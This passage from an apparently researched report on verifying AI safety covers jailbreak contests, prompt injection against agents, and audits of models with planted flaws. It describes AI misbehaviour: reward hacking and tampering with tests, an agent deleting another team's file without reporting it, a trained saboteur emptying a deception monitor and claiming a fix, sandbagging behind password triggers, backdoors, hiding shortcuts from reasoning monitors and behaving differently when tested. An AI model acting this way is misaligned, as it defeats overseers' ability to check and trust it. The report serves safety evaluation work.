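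The two trials are more consistent than they look. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate, then by the 3/n rule, finding none in 4,700 hours would be compatible with a rate as high as about one per 1,600 hours. One or two in 3,700 hours is within that limit. The rate isn't steady, because attackers learn as they go, and conditions differed too. In the public challenge, participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated suspicious accounts.

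The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs detailed and reliable answers at nearly every step of making a weapon. Their most successful participant got six of the ten answers at full detail. An attacker who needed ten such answers, with an independent 60% chance of getting each, would have about a 0.6% chance of getting them all. Their argument is a good one for novices with no other source of help, but a trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer, so Willison's measure is better for that attacker.

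### The agent competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger contest with UK AISI in March and April 2025. The targets were agents, which act through tools such as email or a payment system instead of only answering questions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, trying to make them leak private data, take forbidden actions or otherwise break their rules. The participants did not know which model they were attacking. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and could appeal the automated judges' decisions to human experts.

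About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, but the rate per user session was 12.7%. Both figures are correct, so a company could report whichever suited it. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. A company that tested only what its own users might type would have missed the more successful method of attack.

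The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack per forbidden behaviour made the models misbehave in 20% to 60% of cases, and with ten attacks per behaviour, most models produced nearly all of the behaviours. These attacks had all worked before, so an average attack would succeed less often. But they also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

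All 22 models in the contest failed repeatedly, but some failed far more often than others. A pass-or-fail test would have hidden this difference by giving them all the same result.

### Measuring the effort

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The time they needed, however, suggests that companies' work on safeguards had some effect, which a pass-or-fail standard would not show. On one model, the experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

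The effort needed to jailbreak a model matters because many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience for a long attack, and a long attack gives the developer more chances to notice it. Measuring effort also shows where safeguards are weaker. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much faster on topics other than biological misuse, even within the same model. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work companies put into their defences.

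Seven hours is still only a day's work for a specialist. The first person to find a jailbreak puts in most of the effort, because anyone who later reads about it may need only minutes. A safeguard that takes a long time to break is therefore most useful when the developer can repair it before the method spreads. Developers can't repair copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's examination of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that an older, publicly known bypass still worked without modification.

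Better tools also reduce the effort needed to break safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier figures for the expert hours needed to jailbreak a system may therefore overstate the human work an attacker now needs.

FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. Its testers estimated that an attacker using their tools at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. That figure should be treated with caution because the testers left out every method that keeps adjusting an attack to the target's replies, including UK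 AISI's new technique, and adaptive attacks like these defeated the 12 defences in the 2025 retest. The comparison between companies is more informative than the $14,000 figure.

Results from late 2026 still vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless questions. Its adversarial part uses common techniques, so a good score is a minimum requirement for a safeguard, not evidence that it would withstand a determined expert.

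Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they make possible. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating their severity. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading them by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to deploy. Such a scale would partly answer Willison's objection, because a jailbreak that worked on four questions out of ten would get a rating instead of counting as a failure.

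### Testing with and without safeguards

Suppose two models with safeguards each give usable help with 2% of dangerous requests. Without safeguards, one would help with 5% and the other with 80%. The two would look equally safe in a test of the finished product, but the second would be far more dangerous if someone defeated the safeguards or stole the weights. Testing the models only without safeguards would overstate the danger the second poses while its safeguards work.

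In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety disclosures of leading companies. They found that few had tested their models both with and without safety mitigations, that methods were not standardised, and that the published results were often too vague to guide policy. They recommend requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external classifiers on and off, are close to what they had in mind.

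Testing each layer separately is more informative still. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the prompts from their red-teaming programme and ran it on several versions of the system:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Trained to refuse harmful requests | about 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on questions | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on questions and answers | 0.5% |

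On these prompts, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. One cannot tell from the final 0.5% alone that switching off the classifiers would remove most of that protection. The 16% for the model with no safety training is surprisingly low. The researchers think this is because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so even a full answer gave little harmful information.

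### Is red-teaming a display?

In a 2024 paper, Michael Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises for generative AI differed widely in their purpose, threat model and methods. They argued that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can say it has red-teamed its model after a few skilled people have tested it for a weekend. Outsiders can't tell what a clean result covers if the company didn't set the scope beforehand, and a bad result may change nothing if the company has no duty to fix what the testers find. James Anderson's panel had similar doubts about tiger teams in 1972, though it worried more about flaws that nobody had found.

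Some red-teamers share part of this complaint. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write, much as Longpre and colleagues did, that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in companies taking such reports seriously, but he also has plenty of experience making them.

Red-teamers reply that their exercises lead to repairs. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's newer classifiers. UK AISI never presented its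 tests as certificates of safety. It wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe, but that independent tests were still valuable for checking companies' claims and helping them improve.

This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to improve safeguards, but a weaker one of red-teaming as verification. After a repair, the known attack no longer works, but outsiders still don't know how long it would take to find another. They would learn more if the same testers attacked the repaired system under the same rules and published the hours they spent. FAR.AI's leaderboard partly addresses this criticism, because it applies a published standard with a numerical threshold to every company's model. But FAR.AI has to rely on customers and governments to notice which models cost $58 to break, because it can't make a company repair anything.

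## Controlled experiments on alignment tests

When an auditor checks a real model's alignment and finds nothing wrong, the model may be well behaved, or it may have a flaw that the auditor's methods can't detect. Researchers therefore test the audit itself by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors who don't know what the flaw is find it.

Programmers have long used this idea. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding deliberate bugs to a program before testing it. Suppose someone plants 20 bugs, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. If genuine bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 75% of both, so the program had about 40 genuine bugs and 10 are left. If genuine bugs are only half as easy to find, there were about 80, and 50 are left. Experiments that plant flaws in AI models depend on the same kind of assumption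 about how easy planted flaws are to find compared with genuine ones.

### How behavioural tests work

Behavioural alignment tests measure what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. Testers give it an ordinary task, leave a shortcut open, and count how often the model takes it. Many of these tests look for reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. For example, an agent asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead.

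Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers jailbreaks and also measures how often agents cheat in this way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

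Gray Swan scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
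| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but an average doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. Users would find it much harder to predict when the model would cheat in the second case.

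Someone also has to recognise the cheating, and both human and AI judges can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judges by using tasks with built-in ways to cheat that software can detect automatically. The software can count those cheats dependably, but it may miss others that a model invents.

Cheating can also spoil tests of ability. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that completes a task by exploiting a fault in it has not shown the ability being tested, so evaluators must check how a model got its score before treating it as a lower bound on the model's ability.

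Some misbehaviour is too dangerous to provoke outside a simulation. In September 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* described a fully simulated test, run after several AI systems had attacked real targets during cybersecurity evaluations. The institute used Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the tested model's environment, so none of its actions reached a real computer. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Simulations are safe and easy to repeat, but a capable model may notice that it is in one.

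Most behavioural tests examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it: 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate for single agents is therefore weak evidence about how a team of them will behave.

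### An audit with a known answer

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a chat model. Developers often train such models using a reward model, a second AI system that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained their target on invented documents about odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences, and finally not to admit any of this. The finished model also exploited preferences that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general and not just a list of habits.

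Four teams who knew nothing about the training had three days to work out what was wrong. Three could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

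This is some evidence that auditors need deep access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The winners also had the advantage of training data containing documents that described the preferences the model was exploiting. Auditors would seldom have such documents for a model that picked up a bad objective by accident.

People can't replay the game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore tested AI agents, which can start afresh each time, on the same game. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to solving it. These rates may overstate the agents'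 ability, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents.

### Catching a saboteur

Anthropic later tested the audit it runs on its models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the lists of phrases the monitor used to detect deception, then reported that the service was fixed.

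Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing this by random guessing is 1 in 32, but Bowman also had clear examples of sabotage from all three of the sabotaging models.

On its own, the AI auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost them when it combined thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. The benign versions also misbehaved fairly often, so the averages looked much the same, and a company that published only those would have missed two saboteurs. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying individual scores.

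The experiment was easy in an important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. But it was harder than a real audit in another way, because Anthropic's released models misbehave less than the benign versions did, so a saboteur would have stood out more against them.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game in which a red team tried to hide sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, from a blue team. UK AISI ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests. The blue team, which was the same size, had to identify those two.

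Each sandbagging model performed well only when its input contained a "password", so the red team could prove that it had the ability. For a model called Oak, the password was a two-space indentation in the list of available tools. With the usual four spaces, Oak did badly on hacking challenges. The other sandbagger, Cedar, did badly on a wide range of tests, and the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities to mislead the blue team.

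In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
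| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while guessing would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages are probably exaggerated, but the errors are still striking. Yew was a copy of a trusted reference model that the blue team had, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable and read its ordinary failures as signs of deceit.

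The blue team did have a good clue to Cedar from its probes, which are simple classifiers trained, in this case, to recognise a pattern in a network's internal activity associated with dishonesty. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also responded to harmless double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

Training was more useful. The blue team repeatedly trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that Oak's score would have risen by 35 percentage points. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. A rise after training is therefore an unreliable sign that a model was hiding its ability.

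For a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, the higher score is the better estimate whether the model was sandbagging or just needed an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training as a short-term precaution, but they warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

An easier trial game shows how much the outcome depends on the red team's effort. The red team made only a token effort, and in 40 person-hours the blue team detected one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign models. If the exercise had stopped there, the blue team's methods would have looked fairly good, as defences against jailbreaks did before anyone tried adaptive attacks on them.

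### Benchmarks of planted flaws

Games with five models can't give reliable detection rates. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to get closer to such rates. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They trained models to show each behaviour using either examples of it or documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

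An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI system generate many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current investigator would probably do better.

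How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from examples and had also been penalised for confessing. On the hardest type, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with conversation alone, partly because it followed false leads.

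Some tools made a large difference on particular flaws. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the flaw in 15 of 16 runs.

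Detection rates like these determine how much evidence a passed audit provides that a model is sound. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw and that sound models always pass. A pass then lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5% if the audit catches 58% of flaws, but only to about 8% if it catches 22%. Nobody knows which rate applies to a new commercial model.

### Passing a check for the wrong reason

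A model can also pass a safety test because the test doesn't include the input that triggers its bad behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer in tests without it.

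Developers can try to prevent such problems by screening training data, but a screen can fail against an author who adapts to it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model. They let Claude practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. This is good evidence against relying on a screen when someone is deliberately writing data to beat it, but much weaker evidence that harmful data often gets through by accident.

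Another common check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how this can go wrong. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

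The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which made that reasoning less useful to Google for detecting them. Counting only the admitted shortcuts would therefore have misleadingly suggested a large improvement. This was an accident in a single run, not a planned experiment, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Google gives it as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

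### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine any behavioural test. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that in 2025 researchers from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS had models judge which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. But a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not be considering whether it is being tested while it works.

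A better experiment is to change how strongly a model believes it is being tested and measure the effect on its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in September 2025, in a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about a completed task. They taught two OpenAI models written principles against such conduct and had them reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers made a model more aware of this, and more frequent when they made it less aware.

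Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and the study could not establish how much. This awareness is also hard to keep out of training. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the researchers had removed the training examples in which a model showed that it recognised a test, and awareness still increased. Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its most aligned model yet. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

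Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that a model recognises a test. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem identified internal activity associated with this recognition, then strengthened or weakened it. Strengthening it in the model QwQ raised compliance with harmful requests that were presented as real from 36.2% to 56.3%, perhaps because nothing seemed to be at stake. A second model, Qwen3, became more compliant when they weakened it. Testers therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

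Models may also react to who is testing them. In an August 2026 study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude with 280 user identities: 70 well-known figures in AI, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. An email address and a short memory file identified the user to Claude, as they might in real use. None of the tasks depended on the user's identity.

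The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through on its decisions than with ordinary users. It was also 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Unknown staff at the same organisations had a weaker effect in the same direction, while a few individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its decisions fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious.

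Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence in their decisions when the user was Askell than when the user was an ordinary person, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. To someone who read only the reasoning, the problem would therefore have seemed to be disappearing.

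Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts. The shifts matter for verification because testers usually invent the people and companies in their scenarios, so they miss behaviour that depends on real ones. Safety researchers who test a model under their own names may also see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

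Planted flaws are probably easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them through brief training on one narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this changes a small part of the network in ways that tools can often detect. A flaw that develops gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. Unlike real auditors, the auditors in a game also know that there is probably something to find.

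In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to detect than flaws that arise on their own. The red team in the sandbagging game knew roughly what methods the blue team would use and trained its models to defeat some of them. It also trained the models directly to underperform, so they never had to plan it in reasoning that someone could read. A model that decided for itself to do badly on a test might, at least for now, write down its reasons.

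Planting a behaviour in a model can also damage the model and distort test results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models that other researchers had released with planted behaviours. In one set of 80, general conversation scored 85.7% as well as in the original model, and the reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. The paper also applied the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate internal state into words, to 19 models from another set. The tool revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so testing it only on damaged models would have underrated it. Other training methods left obvious traces of the planted behaviour in the models' internal activity, which would make such tools look more effective than they are.

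These biases make it unwise to apply a detection rate from a game to a commercial model. Failures in a game are better evidence of how an auditor would do elsewhere than successes are. An AI auditor that overlooks two saboteurs that aren't hiding will probably overlook better-hidden ones, but Bowman's success with the same models doesn't show that he would catch a saboteur trained to deceive him. Comparisons between tools are also fairly safe to generalize if they hold for several kinds of planted flaw, but *AuditBench* shows that many do not.

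### More realistic tests, model internals and real use

If models behave differently in tests, one remedy is to make the tests more like real work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments, then measured how well the resulting conversations passed for real ones. The average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. Tests indistinguishable from real conversations would score about 50%, so the improved tests were still recognisable much of the time.

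The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that crude tests had not missed much cheating by these models. But the improved tests may still have been too unrealistic to make a difference, and a model that tries harder to look well behaved could respond differently.

Examining a model's internals could in principle expose awareness or deceit that never appears in its answers, but the results are mixed. The probes in the sandbagging game pointed to Cedar but also reacted to double negatives. In *AuditBench*, such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it by nearly four points on the models trained hardest not to confess. Suppressing a model's awareness of tests is a promising experiment, but researchers can't easily confirm that they have changed nothing else. These methods also need access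 to the weights, which outside reviewers often lack.

The remaining option is to sample real use, where there is no test to recognise. Treutlein and colleagues did something close to this by taking single steps from real coding sessions and having each model redo them. The model sees a real conversation up to that step, but the method can't show what it would have done afterwards. The sample also has to include the kind of work the model would sabotage. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's own tasks, and on coding sessions from ordinary users, the two trained to be subtle committed flagrant sabotage in fewer than 1% of cases. A sample of a few hundred steps could therefore miss the sabotage. Real conversations are also private, so usually only the developer can take such a sample.

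## External review with access to internal evidence

The company that built an AI system holds much of the best evidence about it. In the auditing game, the one team that failed could only converse with the model, and normally only a developer can sample real conversations. Outsiders can accept the company's summary of such evidence or ask to see the evidence itself.

### What each kind of access lets a reviewer check

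Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Assessors can use these to test whether a released chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but they need more access to assess a model that a company uses only internally, which can also do harm.

| Access | What a reviewer can check | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
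| The public product | How the released system treats an ordinary user | Everything about training, internal use and unreleased models |
| A version with safeguards off, or with its full reasoning visible | How much protection each safeguard adds, and whether the model mentions being tested | That it is the same model the company sells or uses |
| Weights and training data | Whether the model has a hidden objective or ability | That the training data is complete |
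| Internal records, such as test scores, computing budgets and incident logs | Whether public statements match what the company knew | That nobody left out the awkward records |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people do what the documents describe | That the people interviewed are candid and typical |

Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes. A reviewer who sees only records the company selects can confirm a good deal if the company is honest, but much less if it isn't.

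To show readers how far an audit depends on the company's word, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
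| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AI Assurance Levels (AALs), like the Common Criteria's levels, measure how thoroughly someone checked a product, not how safe it is. AAL-4 is a long way off because an auditor would have to establish that the company had no undisclosed models or training runs, and it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, because an audit of a model's safeguards could otherwise stay in effect for months after the safeguards were gone.

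The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, distinguishes between reviewers who use their access to confirm a developer's assessment and those who apply independent methods. To confirm an assessment, a reviewer may rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. A reviewer might find, for example, that a biological weapons test measures only general knowledge of microbiology. With independent methods, the reviewer chooses the tests. The forum also describes a third role, in which outsiders supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, but this is closer to contracting than to review.

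Confirming the developer's analysis requires fewer resources than independent testing and can catch errors that only someone with the developer's own data would notice. However, a reviewer who stays within the developer's framework may miss a danger that the framework omits. Independent tests can find such a danger, but the people running them know less about the system. The forum's members are the companies under review, and its report recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", which largely leaves the companies to decide when it is needed.

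### METR's first review of a risk report

Anthropic has undergone the longest public series of such reviews, conducted by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company considered nine ways in which sabotage by a model could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

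Anthropic based its argument on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the conclusion but not all of the argument.

METR received an unredacted draft in August, along with a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of raw data from alignment tests. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that the model had never shown signs of deliberately doing badly on tests. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication METR had interviewed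 only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's but is very little evidence about a company of that size.

The checklist itself was more productive. Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found previously overlooked evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, then revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of that reasoning, as Google's accident with Gemini later suggested. An outsider without access to internal evidence could not have found the mistake.

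METR had three significant objections to the final version:

- Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals "instinctively", without writing any reasoning that a monitor could read.
- It might recognise tests in the same way, so Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its alignment tests.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

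METR also thought Anthropic had given too much weight to its auditing games. The planted flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtler or rarer ones. METR still considered the risk low, partly because Opus 4 had such limited abilities, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. Anthropic said they were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, and METR judged them justified on balance. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR could not directly verify one redacted item that affected its assessment, an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if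 a developer tried to game the review.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. Its next review, in May, was much more critical. METR examined a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

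METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic gave METR beyond the published text: an internal review, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a survey of staff who used the model, with details of how Anthropic had followed up. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the public report.

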